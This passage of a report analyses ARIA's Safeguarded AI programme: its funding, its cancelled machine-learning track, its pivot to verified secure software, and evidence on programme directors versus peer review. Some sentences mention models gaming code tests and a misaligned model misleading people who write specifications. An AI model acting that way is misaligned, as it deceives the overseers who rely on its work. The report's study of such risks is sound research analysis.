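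He kept the original aim. The "acute risk period" appears in the thesis as part of a simple game-theory model in which two powers each choose whether to race ahead with ordinary AI or use superhuman AI only inside safeguarded systems.

Some invented numbers show how it works. Say that each side scores 40 if both race. If only one races, it scores 70 and the other scores 10. What happens next depends on the score when both are cautious:

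- If mutual caution gives each side 30, both prefer to race and there is nothing to negotiate. The thesis calls this deadlock.
- If it gives 60, both would gain from mutual caution, but each can do better still by racing alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If it gives 80, caution is the best reply to caution. This is a stag hunt, in which cooperation is stable once each side expects it of the other.

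Caution is worth more if safeguarded AI earns money in the meantime and the wait is short. Dalrymple supposed that people currently expected the safe route to take 30 years and yield 3 per cent of the profit from unconstrained AI, which puts the world in deadlock. He hoped a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent, enough for a stag hunt. The promise of economic benefit was therefore part of the safety argument, as well as helping the programme meet ARIA's tests.

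This is a clever way to connect a grid controller to human survival, but the connection is weak. The numbers are Dalrymple's assumptions about what people believed, not measurements. One demonstration in a narrow field seems unlikely to persuade governments and AI companies that the safe route is 17 years shorter than they thought. Even in a stag hunt, a side that expects the other to race should race too, because 40 is better than 10. Each side would need a way to check on the other. This was one of Dalrymple's reasons for keeping the tooling open, so that rivals could verify proofs about each other's systems.

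### What changed after the feedback

ARIA revised the thesis at least twice in response to public comments and expert advice. The first changes were mostly practical. ARIA had planned to open the applications track last, but some readers worried that the tools might not suit anyone's needs. It moved the first applications call forward to follow the theory call, so that potential users could influence the design.

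In a later revision, ARIA loosened what counted as a guarantee. The original machine-learning track required a proven upper bound on the chance of harm. If the model is right, the true chance cannot exceed that bound. The revision also allowed some estimates that approach the right answer as computing power grows, provided an adversarial search had looked for the worst case.

Suppose a program simulates 3,000 power-station failures chosen at random from the model, and the frequency stays within its limits every time. A statistician could then be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a breach is below about one in a thousand. But if engineers know only the range of *H*, the measure of stored energy in the earlier example, the program also has to search that range for the most dangerous value. It might miss that value, whereas a proof by branch and bound would not.

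The weaker standard made the track more feasible and still fitted the broad definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It also brought the programme closer to the testing that Dalrymple had criticised. The subtitle of the thesis changed from "constructing guaranteed safety" to "Constructing safety by design".

The change suited Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In some of his research, he trains networks to estimate probabilities that are too hard to calculate exactly. ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024) announced his appointment on 7 August. As Scientific Director, he would give scientific and strategic advice across the programme, especially on machine learning and applications, while Dalrymple remained in charge as programme director. ARIA did not attribute the weaker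 standard to any one person, so Bengio's part in it is uncertain.

In the same revision, ARIA moved the work on how groups should agree on acceptable risks from the machine-learning track to tooling, where several teams could do it openly. It also added plans for joint workshops, research visits and working groups with other countries, which a research agency can arrange without a treaty. These replaced the consortium in Dalrymple's 2023 timetable.

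### How ARIA chose the theory teams

The theory call opened first. Applicants whose full proposals made the shortlist met Dalrymple to discuss any serious concerns before the final choice, and ARIA promised them a decision on 10 July 2024. It chose 22 theory projects, which would receive an average of about £160,000 each if ARIA spent exactly the £3.5 million it had advertised. ARIA calls the people and teams it funds "Creators".

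The funded teams had less freedom than an ordinary research grant allows. ARIA gave them the shared goal of writing a single definition of the new languages, about as long as a dissertation. In the programme thesis, Dalrymple expected them to switch problems every few months, or even monthly, if that made sense. He would judge them largely by how much they built on each other's work.

The work involved technical questions such as the order in which a model should settle different kinds of uncertainty, which came up at the December 2023 workshop. Dalrymple wanted models to combine ordinary probability with uncertainty for which nobody has probabilities, as Kosoy's theory does. Suppose two power lines, A and B, serve a town. A storm brings down one of them at random, and a fault disables one of them, but nobody knows how likely it is to be A or B. The town loses power only if the storm and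 the fault hit different lines. If the model settles the fault first, the worst-case chance of a blackout is one half. If it settles the storm first, the worst-case chance is 1, because the fault could always hit the other line.

The answer therefore depends on the order in which a modeller writes two lines of a program. This is a serious problem because the language is meant for specialists with no training in this mathematics. Workshop participants asked whether a different construction could make the order irrelevant.

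Other teams worked on the proofs. Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham studied supermartingale certificates, which extend Lyapunov functions to systems that involve chance. The Lyapunov function described earlier gives every state of the grid a height. In a supermartingale certificate, the height may sometimes rise but must not rise on average. If the height is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, then a system that starts at a height of 0.001 has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever becoming unsafe.

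### Who got the money

Universities led sixteen of the 22 theory projects. Thirteen of these were led from British universities, including three from Oxford, and the other three from Pisa and Tallinn. The mix of institutions was different for the social-science work and for the opportunity seeds, a separate set of smaller awards.

| Funding | Projects | At universities | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
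| Theory | 22 | 16 | 2 nonprofits, 2 independent researchers, 1 company, and the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification |
| Social science and governance | 6 | 2 | 4 institutes and foundations |
| Opportunity seeds | 15 | 4 | 9 other organisations or research groups, and 2 people listed without a host |

Only two of the theory projects were at organisations closely connected to the early donors. Kosoy had one through ALTER, and David Jaz Myers had the other at Topos Research UK, the British sister of the Topos Institute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported both ALTER and the Topos Institute. Most of the other researchers specialised in category theory (the mathematics of how structures fit together), programming languages or formal verification. Judging by their projects, many were new to AI safety as donors and forum writers understood it, although some, such as Alessandro Abate at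 Oxford, already worked on proofs about learned controllers.

The clearest contribution of public money was ARIA's open call, which drew in a much larger academic field than the donors had reached. Dalrymple already knew part of that field, and nine of the 22 projects had a leader whose work the revised thesis cites. Some overlap is natural in a small specialism, where a director who knows the literature will recognise the strongest applicants. Whether the overlap gave too much weight to one person's view depends on ARIA's safeguards.

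ARIA may have paid for work that would have happened anyway. A project called "Syntax and Semantics for Multimodal Petri Nets" could easily appear on a list of ordinary computer-science grants. ARIA's best reply is that it funded a joint effort, since a research council would seldom ask 22 groups to agree on one language, but that reply holds only if the groups produce one.

For the social-science call, ARIA had expected to fund two to four teams, mostly academic, but it chose six, four of them from outside universities. The teams ARIA lists include the Institute for Law & AI, whose project was on AI systems that obey the law, and the AI & Democracy Foundation, which would work on ways for the public to deliberate about specifications. Markus Brill at Warwick would study how to combine different people's preferences about safety.

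The applications teams began by talking to possible customers. According to ARIA, one team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply and built mathematical models of their supply chains. ARIA opened the call for the tooling software and its interfaces later, once the theory teams had something to build on (ARIA, 2025).

The opportunity seeds stayed closest to the original community. These awards, of up to £500,000 each and £7.5 million in total, are outside the Safeguarded AI programme but within Dalrymple's wider area. The recipients listed in ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* include two AI safety research organisations, Redwood Research and Timaeus. They also include Joar Skalse, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and Deger Turan, who had led the 2023 prototype roadmap and was now at the forecasting organisation Metaculus.

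Kosoy also received a seed, through the organisation CORAL, for her learning-theoretic agenda. It funded that agenda in its own right, not only the part Dalrymple had borrowed, so ARIA took up two agendas from the philanthropic period.

Several people won more than one award. Giacobbe had a theory project and shared a seed award and a social-science project. Sam Staton at Oxford had a theory project and shared a seed award. This may reflect the shortage of people with the right skills, but it means the 43 projects in the table represent fewer than 43 independent teams.

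The seeds were also open to critics. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a notice for applicants, invited constructive criticism of the assumptions behind Safeguarded AI, as well as joint projects between supporters and sceptics. Funders rarely offer to pay for criticism of their own programmes. None of the fifteen project titles suggests that ARIA funded such criticism.

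## How much of the original agenda survived the changes of 2025 and 2026?

The machine-learning track never got its organisation. ARIA opened the final competition for the £18 million grant in June 2025, with a deadline of 1 October, but then stopped it without choosing a winner.

### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning track

In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple described the decision to end a track that had nearly a third of the programme's budget. He had told Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select no team. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised that he could abandon the selection so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed. They then called the chief executive, Ilan Gur, who also agreed.

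Dalrymple's stated reason was that frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, were improving faster than he had expected. In 2024 he thought ARIA would need to pay a dedicated team to develop AI that could draft world models and search for proofs. He now expected AI companies to produce many of these abilities anyway. Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had surprised him, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, had also exceeded expectations. He stressed that he was responding to a run of four or five models rather than one.

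This is a good reason to drop part of the track. Proofs that a computer can check are a kind of code, so a model that gets better at programming will probably get better at finding them. It is less clear that the model will also notice when a description of the electricity grid leaves out something important. ARIA had also wanted its £18 million to fund an organisation with a board able to withhold dangerous results, which faster progress could not provide. The programme still funds research on governance, but nobody has taken on that board's job.

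Dalrymple linked his expectation of choosing nobody to the falling value of the work, and did not blame the applicants. But ARIA's conditions were demanding, and he may not have seen every application when he spoke to his colleagues, so a shortage of suitable teams could also have contributed. The speed of the decision hurt the teams that applied. ARIA had paid a handful of them to develop full proposals and had invited others to apply without payment.

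The £18 million went to the tooling track. ARIA had earlier offered £3.5 million for theory and, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for applicants, *ARIA*, £14.2 million for the software platform and its interfaces. The transfer roughly doubled the combined amount in those two calls. In the interview, Dalrymple said the toolkit would no longer be mainly for controlling physical systems such as grids, but would also help people verify software and computer chips and audit groups of AI agents working together.

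Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would use the toolkit, which ARIA will release as open source, to train their next models. A model rewarded for writing code that passes tests can learn to write code that works only on the tested inputs. Cheating a proof checker would be much harder, because a proof has to cover every input. He called this a win-win, since better models would make the toolkit more useful.

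He may be right, but the companies would gain more capable models as well as more reliable ones. ARIA had planned to keep its own machine-learning research secret to prevent misuse. Under the new plan, companies would do much of that research and set their own rules for it.

### The end of the grid demonstrations

ARIA's applications track began with nine teams, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). A second phase was supposed to take the best ideas towards real use in fields such as energy and medicine, but ARIA cancelled it early in 2026. ARIA let the nine projects run to their planned end, considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well, and moved the track's main focus to cybersecurity.

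ARIA's explanation was that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can do both great good and great harm. The hypothesis mattered because ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to give customers access to powerful AI than an open-ended chat service. Suppose a model can design both medicines and poisons. If its developer keeps it off the market, drug companies might welcome a gatekeeper that lets them use the model for one checked purpose. But those companies have less reason to accept a slower and narrower service if anyone can already talk to the model.

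ARIA's point about demand is reasonable, but it doesn't show that gatekeepers have become less necessary. A dangerous model in general use makes the original safety problem worse. ARIA also conflates how capable a model is with whether its developer releases it. Fast progress alone could not have falsified a hypothesis about release, and ARIA named no model whose release had done so.

Around the same time, Dalrymple decided to become the programme's technical advisor, and Ammann replaced him as director. She had worked on the programme since before it began, and ARIA said she had in effect been running it with him. She also came from the nonprofit side of AI safety. She had founded Principles of Intelligence, which brings together AI researchers, neuroscientists and physicists to study the foundations of intelligent behaviour. ARIA promised that the tooling teams would keep their contracts,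 funding and objectives.

Kathleen Fisher, who had led DARPA's HACMS programme on hack-resistant vehicles, also replaced Gur as ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, according to The Sociable's *UK ARIA announces 7 research opportunities to hack humans, nature & climate* (2026). Dalrymple had cited HACMS the previous November as a reason to work on cybersecurity, and described Fisher as the incoming chief executive. Her appointment suited the new direction, but there is no evidence that she ordered the change.

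### What the second thesis kept

The second thesis, which Ammann published in May 2026, starts from the problem that AI agents can now write software much faster than people can check it. One of her examples is an experiment in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology programs without help, a job that might have taken a person 2 to 17 weeks.

| | First thesis (2024) | Second thesis (2026) |
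|---|---|---|
| Aim | Show that frontier AI can do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees | Make formal modelling and verification fast and cheap enough to keep up with AI |
| Place of the gatekeeper | Central: developers should deploy powerful AI only through one | No longer the goal, though a certified monitor and backup controller remain an option for physical systems |
| Theory of impact | A successful demonstration builds agreement that gatekeepers should be required | Verified products, open tools for others to build on, and evidence that changes what experts think possible |
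| First application | Physical systems, such as energy grids, or fields such as clinical trials | Cybersecurity |
| View of international agreement | Something the programme could help bring about | Less likely to come in time, so the priority is to make society more resilient |

The gatekeeper is the biggest loss. Dalrymple's game-theory argument for it depended on agreement between rival powers. Secure software doesn't need that agreement, since a verified firewall makes a water company safer whatever other countries do. The original plan might have reduced the danger from AI everywhere if enough governments and companies had joined it. ARIA gave it up for a plan that can do some good without them.

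The technical core of guaranteed-safe AI is still there. Dalrymple's leading idea for a new demonstration in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall, a program that decides which packets of data may enter a network. Its specification could include this rule:

for every packet *x*: if the firewall forwards *x*, then the owner's policy allows *x*

The header of an internet packet has at least 160 bits, so there are more than 10⁴⁸ possible headers, too many to test. A proof covers all of them and needs the same three components as before. The world model is now a precise account of how the firewall's code runs on its processor, the specification is the rule, and the verifier is a small program that checks the proof.

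As with the grid controller, the specification can still be wrong. A firewall that blocked everything would satisfy the rule, so the specification would need a second rule requiring the firewall to forward every packet the policy allows. A firewall that met both rules could still leave the network unsafe if the owner's policy was flawed.

The move to cybersecurity has made the world model easier to build, because engineers design processors to behave predictably and document how they work, which isn't true of something like an epidemic. The move therefore avoids much of the objection that the world is too complicated to model, but it also means that a successful firewall would be weak evidence that guaranteed-safe AI could work outside computers. Even so, software is not easy to model. ARIA notes that processor manuals can run to hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose, and that researchers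 still lack good mathematical models for parts of how chips handle memory.

The theory teams' aims have stayed much broader. Ammann wants a single language that can combine most of the kinds of models that scientists use, including models with infinitely many dimensions. Almost the only restriction is that the set of possible states must be "σ-compact", meaning that a sequence of compact pieces can cover it. The number line qualifies because the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on cover it. She compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, which became the theoretical basis of most business databases.

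The language must also handle both ordinary probability and uncertainty that has no probabilities assigned to it, so the feature that Dalrymple took from Kosoy's work has survived. Ammann also still wants other parts of the forum plan, including specifications that compare an AI's actions with doing nothing and bargaining methods for people who disagree about which risks are acceptable.

Her plans for the software platform have a new emphasis because she expects AI agents to be its heaviest users. Thousands of agents might edit a model at once, so the platform has to detect when their changes conflict. The earlier electricity grid example shows why this is difficult. When a one-gigawatt power station was lost, the frequency fell by 0.42 hertz in the two seconds before the batteries responded, and the limit was 0.5 hertz.

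- One agent raises the size of the largest power station to 1.15 gigawatts. The fall becomes 0.48 hertz, which is acceptable.
- Another agent, starting from the original model, allows the batteries 2.3 seconds to respond. The fall is again 0.48 hertz.
- With both changes, the fall is 0.55 hertz and the grid breaches its limit.

Ordinary version control would probably accept both edits because they change different lines. Ammann wants a database that stores the combined model as safe only with a valid proof, and that shows the agents which limit they have broken.

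Her most ambitious application is in science, including models of epidemics, the climate and the economy. In the second thesis, she suggests that researchers may have to verify that a model is consistent instead of correct, because the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain. This would be useful for science, but a consistent model can still be wrong about the world, so verifying consistency would not give the assurance that the forum plan required.

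### Twenty million pounds for cybersecurity

On 20 May 2026 ARIA opened a £20 million call for teams to build secure software with AI and prove that it is secure. The case for doing this now is that AI is making attacks cheaper. In two weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, 14 of them serious. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

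Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find and fix bugs, but they have to close every hole, while an attacker needs only one. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann adds that defenders take time to install each fix, which gives attackers time to act. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once.

Until recently such proofs took too much work. The designers of seL4, the operating-system kernel that DARPA's teams used, needed about 27 person-years to verify 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which AI models had to write programs that provably met 12,504 formal specifications. Without special training, the models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and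 27 per cent in Lean.

These results support ARIA's claim that AI can take over much of the labour. They provide less evidence about the step that Ammann calls genuinely hard, writing a specification that captures what a real system should do, because the benchmark came with specifications already written.

ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue teams", each with about £2.5–3.5 million, and one independent "red team" to attack what they built. The work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, the red team attacks it for a week, and the blue team spends the last week studying the results and choosing a new target with ARIA's approval. A team that started on 1 September 2026 could complete eight cycles before the projects end in November 2027. ARIA expects each blue team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, or up to £1.6 million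 over eight cycles, roughly half of an award. ARIA had once planned to develop its own AI for this work, but it now expects teams to use available AI.

The short cycles are a sensible answer to the problem that ended the machine-learning track. If AI improves faster than expected, a team can choose a harder target within weeks, without ARIA having to cancel anything. The attacks are a weaker part of the design. DARPA gave its hackers six weeks to attack a quadcopter, but ARIA's red team has to attack every blue team's system in one week. The red team can watch the work beforehand and use AI, which should help. Still, if it fails to break a system, that will be weaker evidence that the system is secure than DARPA had.

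ARIA has since chosen eight projects, more than it had planned for in the call. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to the code on millions of Android phones. Eight blue teams at the smallest advertised award would use up the whole £20 million. Yet ARIA's *Funding opportunities* still invites blue teams to apply, and Innovate UK Business Connect gives 31 October 2026 as the next cut-off. Either some awards are smaller than ARIA advertised or ARIA has found more money.

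ARIA estimated the benefits much less carefully than it designed the call. It starts from a European figure of £5 trillion for the worldwide cost of cybercrime in 2020, and attributes 30 to 40 per cent of such costs to attacks on the behaviour of software. The rest come from attacks that proofs about code do not prevent, such as deceiving staff or tampering with suppliers. ARIA concludes that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. Saving that much would require preventing most software attacks worldwide, but eight projects can verify only a few components. The value of those components will depend on who installs them, which is why ARIA also judges applicants on their plans for adoption.

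### What the teams have produced

The main promised result of the theory work was a single definition of the new languages. In May 2026, about two years after choosing the teams, ARIA still said it aimed to deliver this. Some of the theory projects may have been ending by then. ARIA's *Funded projects* later marked at least seven of the 22 as closed and at least eleven as active. The closed projects include Kosoy's and an Edinburgh project on the "core representation" underlying safeguarded AI. They may have reached their planned end, but fewer teams now remain to finish the definition.

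In April 2026, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead an active theory project, released a paper on how to combine Lyapunov functions, the certificates that assign a height to every state of a system. The paper uses "assume-guarantee" reasoning, a general method in which engineers prove each part of a system safe on the assumption that the neighbouring parts behave as specified. They might prove that Scotland's grid is stable if the flow of power from England stays within a limit, and then prove that England's grid keeps the flow within that limit. They would also have to prove the reverse, without arguing in a circle. If the method works for realistic systems, nobody would need to find one enormous certificate for the whole of Britain's grid.

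Other papers on Ammann's reading list are harder to credit to ARIA. Alessandro Abate and Mirco Giacobbe, who both lead theory projects, published one of them with two colleagues in 2021, before the agency existed. Their paper is evidence that ARIA chose people who already had experience in this kind of work. The programme itself has produced few technical results so far.

### Good management, with a narrower purpose

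ARIA handled much of this well. Its leaders decided not to award the £18 million they had advertised, explained why, and moved the money to work that better AI would make more useful. Many public funders would have gone ahead because they had advertised the money, and the winner might have spent two years building what companies were about to sell. ARIA also kept its promises to existing teams. Dalrymple gave up a large part of his own design, which suggests he was not protecting a favourite idea.

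But the argument that justified the first cancellation also weakens the case for what replaced it. If companies will soon produce AI that is good at proofs, they may also produce good tools for proofs, and the programme would then fail ARIA's own requirement that it be needed. ARIA points to growing investment in this area and cites a set of tools for AI-assisted specification and verification from Atlas Computing. Atlas, a nonprofit, set out in 2024 to build things peripheral to Dalrymple's plan, but tools of this kind are now close to its centre. ARIA's best case for funding the work is that companies have little reason to build a shared platform that their rivals can use, or to harden unglamorous software in power stations and waterworks.

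The more serious worry is that the programme's safety aim has changed. The first thesis responded to the danger that a very powerful AI might itself cause a catastrophe. The second is mainly about people who use AI to attack computers, and about mistakes in AI-written software. These are real dangers, and the work overlaps with the older concern where teams build software to contain AI agents or help people supervise them. Ammann and her new science lead, Agustín Martínez Suñé, also both have backgrounds in AI safety, and he helps run a fellowship in it. But a secure phone or firewall would not stop a company from deploying an AI that nobody can control.

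The new plan assumes that frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030", which Ammann lists as an open question. Part of the original protection remains, because a proof can be checked without trusting the AI that found it. But AI will also help people write specifications and decide what to verify, and there a misaligned model could mislead them without producing a false proof. The forum plan had people review these steps too, but it also required proofs about the AI's policy before it was deployed. The second thesis keeps that requirement only for particular applications, such as a grid controller.

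In August 2026 ARIA merged its fourteen opportunity spaces into seven, and Mathematics for Safe AI became part of "Trust Everything, Everywhere". The Sociable reports that the new area covers tools that let many kinds of minds live together without central control, including ideas as far from the original programme as secure communication between brains. The new label fits the shift from making AI safe to making society more resilient, though it changes little by itself.

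Ammann has postponed the physical applications that would return the programme to its original agenda, but she still lists grid planning, medical devices and drug supply chains as later targets. She asks whether progress will justify another funding call in 2027. Any team funded through that call would have only months to show that proofs can cover a system whose behaviour nobody designed.

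## Do programme directors choose and manage risky research better than peer review?

ARIA let one director design a programme around his own idea and choose the people who would work on it. The case for giving young agendas to funders of this kind rests on five premises:

1. Experts disagree about young agendas, so reviewers give them widely differing scores.
2. Grant agencies average those scores, which puts a disputed proposal behind one that everybody mildly likes.
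3. A well-informed director can tell which disputed proposals deserve money, and will fund them.
4. Directors can change or stop projects that go badly, so their mistakes cost less.
5. The successes are worth more than the mistakes cost.

Most of the evidence comes from two American agencies. At ARPA-E, which funds energy research, programme directors choose the projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund biomedical research, rely on peer review.

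### A safe proposal and a disputed one

Suppose four reviewers mark two proposals out of 5. Proposal A gets four 4s, and proposal B gets two 5s and two 2s. A's mean is 4 and B's is 3.5, so an agency that averages the scores would fund A.

Suppose also that A is certain to yield 10 units of benefit, while B yields 100 if it works and nothing if it fails. If B has a 15 per cent chance of working, its expected benefit is 15 units, and the agency was wrong to choose A. If the chance is 5 per cent, B's expected benefit is only 5 units, and averaging the marks led the agency to the right choice. The marks are the same in both cases, so somebody has to judge how likely B is to work.

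A director helps only if that judgement is good. Say that a share *g* of the proposals that look like B have the 15 per cent chance, and the rest have the 5 per cent chance. The director recognises either kind correctly with probability *q*, funds B when it looks good, and otherwise funds A. The average benefit is then

5 + 5*g* + 5*q*

This is more than A's 10 only if *q* is greater than 1 − *g*. If half of the disputed proposals are good, a director who is right 80 per cent of the time gets 11.5, while one who tosses a coin gets 10, the same as averaging. If only one in five is good, the director has to be right more than 80 per cent of the time to do better than averaging. That is hard in a young field, where most ideas probably fail and nobody has much experience of telling which ones will.

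### Do new ideas divide reviewers?

ARPA-E has outside experts score proposals but lets its programme directors overrule them, so its records show both what reviewers thought and what the director did. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the standard deviation of reviewers' overall scores for an application (roughly, their typical distance from the mean) was above 1 for a fifth of applications. Serious disagreement was therefore fairly common, but these figures don't show whether newer ideas caused more of it.

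Other research suggests a different problem, that reviewers may agree in marking new ideas down. The National Academies cite a randomised experiment by Boudreau and colleagues (2016) in which reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. In a later experiment, reported in *Peer review* (2022), researchers showed reviewers mock comments on proposals and varied the risks and weaknesses described. Risks predicted the reviewers' scores more strongly than strengths did. If all four reviewers gave a new proposal a 2, a director could still fund it, but without the support of any reviewer.

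ARPA-E's reviewers were friendlier to risk. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) compared the wording of 3,561 ARPA-E reviews with their scores. Reviewers who called a proposal "risky" or "ambitious" gave higher scores on average. The word "novel" was not associated with higher or lower scores, and "unrealistic" was associated with lower ones. Reviewers may have favoured risk because ARPA-E had asked for high-risk ideas in its first call. If so, a grant agency could get some of the same effect by telling its reviewers that it wants high-risk ideas.

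No reviewers' scores are known for the guaranteed-safe AI agenda as a whole. The early objections to the Open Agency Architecture show that informed people disagreed about it, but many of those people were sympathisers on a forum. A panel of computer scientists might have split similarly, or might have agreed that the plan was hopeless.

### Does peer review penalise risk?

The largest study of whether peer review penalises risky research suggests that it does. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined 103,164 cycles of the NIH's main research grant between 1980 and 2015. When a cycle ends, the scientist can compete for another, and an expert panel's scores strongly influence who wins. The study measured risk in four ways and compared renewal rates for the riskiest and safest tenths of grants, allowing for differences between investigators,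 institutions and grants.

| Measure of risk | Lower renewal rate for the riskiest tenth | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme results, either breakthroughs or failures | 9.5 percentage points | 20.5% |
| Work that disrupts existing knowledge instead of consolidating it | 11.1 points | 24.4% |
| A move away from the investigator's own earlier work | 6.9 points | 15.2% |
| Distance from what others in the field were studying | 4.0 points | 9.5% |

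The penalty was larger for new investigators and tended to be larger for more novel research, which is a disadvantage for a young agenda that depends on newcomers. But novelty by itself was associated with higher renewal rates, so panels seem to have objected more to uncertain results than to unfamiliar topics. Azoulay and Greenblatt had data only on grants that had already been funded once, and they expect the penalty would look larger if the data included applications rejected at the start.

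Panels may be right to renew risky grants less often. Azoulay and Greenblatt infer how risky a grant was from what it produced in its first cycle, so some panels may have been responding to poor results. The researchers accept that society may benefit from a higher bar for risky work, but they suspect that the bar is too high, partly because, among renewed grants, patents cited the papers from risky projects more often. That could happen if panels renewed only outstanding risky work. It could also happen if a few risky projects were spectacular and those just below the bar were worthless, in which case the panels had set the bar correctly.

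The NIH study also doesn't show that averaging is the cause. If every reviewer marks a proposal down for risk, it will lose under almost any way of combining the marks. *Choose Your Moments* addresses the averaging rule more directly, through an experiment in which a large sample of biomedical researchers chose between proposals with different patterns of scores. Their choices departed systematically from the simple average that agencies typically use, so the rule doesn't simply reflect scientists' own preferences.

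Reviewers' scores do contain some information about quality. Li and Agha (2015) examined 130,000 successful NIH applications (Science in the Classroom, *Does peer review choose the best science?*). According to the National Academies, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7 per cent fewer publications, 15 per cent fewer citations, 19 per cent fewer high-impact publications and 14 per cent fewer follow-on patents. This held even among applicants with similar careers and publication records.

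Later work suggested that the scores were less useful. As Goldstein and Kearney recount, Fang and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the same data and found that scores predicted performance only among the top-ranked grants. Lauer and colleagues (2015) found no link at one NIH institute after adjusting for grant size. Panels can apparently recognise the very best proposals but have trouble ranking the rest. B's two low marks therefore carry some information, though probably less than a strict ranking assumes.

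An agency that distrusts averages can also change how it uses scores without giving the decision to a director. IFP, an American think tank, suggests that agencies try "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer champion a proposal. Either of the two reviewers who admired B could then have saved it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already does something similar by favouring projects that excite at least one of its recommenders. So the evidence against averaging supports using programme directors only if they choose better than a reformed panel would.

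### Do directors choose well?

ARPA-E's programme directors are free to depart from reviewers' scores, and they often do. They are technical experts on three-year terms, so they have no long career at the agency to protect by making safe choices. Goldstein and Kearney studied 1,216 proposals that ARPA-E received between 2009 and 2015, along with 165 finished projects that had received $393 million. They ranked each programme's proposals by mean score and worked out which ones ARPA-E would have funded if it had taken the same number from the top of the list. Under that rule, 55 per cent of the finished projects would not have been funded. The figure would have been closer to 69 per cent if directors had ignored the scores completely, so they did agree with reviewers to some extent.

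Directors also tended to favour proposals like B. Among proposals with the same mean score, they were more likely to fund those on which reviewers disagreed, and they gave more weight to an enthusiastic reviewer than to a critical one. By Goldstein and Kearney's estimates, B in the invented example would be about 11 percentage points more likely than A to win funding, despite its lower mean score. This figure is rough, as another version of their model, which uses the highest, lowest and median scores, gives 4 points.

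Directors also seemed to favour proposals that reviewers called "creative". They were about 38 percentage points more likely to fund a proposal if every reviewer used the word than if none did, given the same mean score. But only 2 per cent of reviews contained the word, and Goldstein and Kearney tested fifteen words, so this one result is weaker evidence than it looks.

Officials who are allowed to take risks do not always do so. NSF once let its staff fund small exploratory projects with less bureaucracy. An evaluation found the grants highly successful, according to the Good Science Project, but staff spent only about 0.6 per cent of the agency's budget on them when they could have spent 5 per cent. Even at ARPA-E, directors differed in how often they chose projects with low scores. The National Academies found that the share of projects chosen despite such scores ranged from about 30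 per cent in one programme to 91 per cent in another. An agenda's chances at a programme-led funder may therefore depend heavily on which director considers it.

It is much harder to say whether ARPA-E's directors chose well. Goldstein and Kearney compared the low-scoring and high-scoring projects that directors had funded, and found little difference in the number of publications, patent applications and signs of commercial progress, such as private investment.

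With only 165 projects, however, the study could have missed a large difference. Projects with low mean scores were an estimated 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, but the margin of error runs from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. Projects that would have lost if judged by their lowest mark were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application. That was one of fifteen comparisons, so it could be chance. It could also mean that the harshest reviewer had noticed a real flaw, which would be a reason to take B's two low marks seriously.

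If the two groups really did perform equally well, the directors may have been skilled at picking the best of the low-scoring proposals. Or the scores may predict so little that a lottery among plausible proposals would have done as well. The results from Fang and Lauer make the second explanation hard to dismiss. It would help to know what became of the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down, but Goldstein and Kearney had no data on them, so they could not tell whether those proposals would have produced more than the ones funded in their place.

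A study of hiring gives some reason for caution about programme directors' discretion. Hoffman and colleagues (2015), whom the National Academies cite, found that people whom managers hired despite low scores on a job test left sooner than people with higher scores. Hiring differs from directing research, and job tests probably predict how long people will stay more accurately than reviewers predict breakthroughs. But the managers, like programme directors who overrule reviewers, presumably thought they had seen something that the test had missed.

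ARPA-E looks better in comparisons of whole agencies. Goldstein and Kearney cite studies in which its projects did well on patents and publications compared with other projects funded by the US Department of Energy, and its start-ups did well compared with other clean-technology firms. In Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, Goldstein said such findings matter because critics assume that high-risk projects will be a worse use of public money. An ARPA-E spokesperson objected that the start-up study had left out companies that grew from university research. These comparisons cannot separate the effect of how ARPA-E chooses projects from the effects of everything else it does differently.

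Goldstein and Kearney also supplied the analysis the National Academies relied on, so the two publications are not independent evidence. Kearney discloses that he invests with a firm that backs some companies funded by ARPA-E. That is no reason to reject the findings, but it would be good for another team to repeat the work.

### Do directors cut their losses?

Every quarter, ARPA-E's directors meet each funded team and rate its progress green, yellow or red. A red project has missed important milestones and may not recover. The director can then change the targets, the budget or the timetable, or recommend ending the project.

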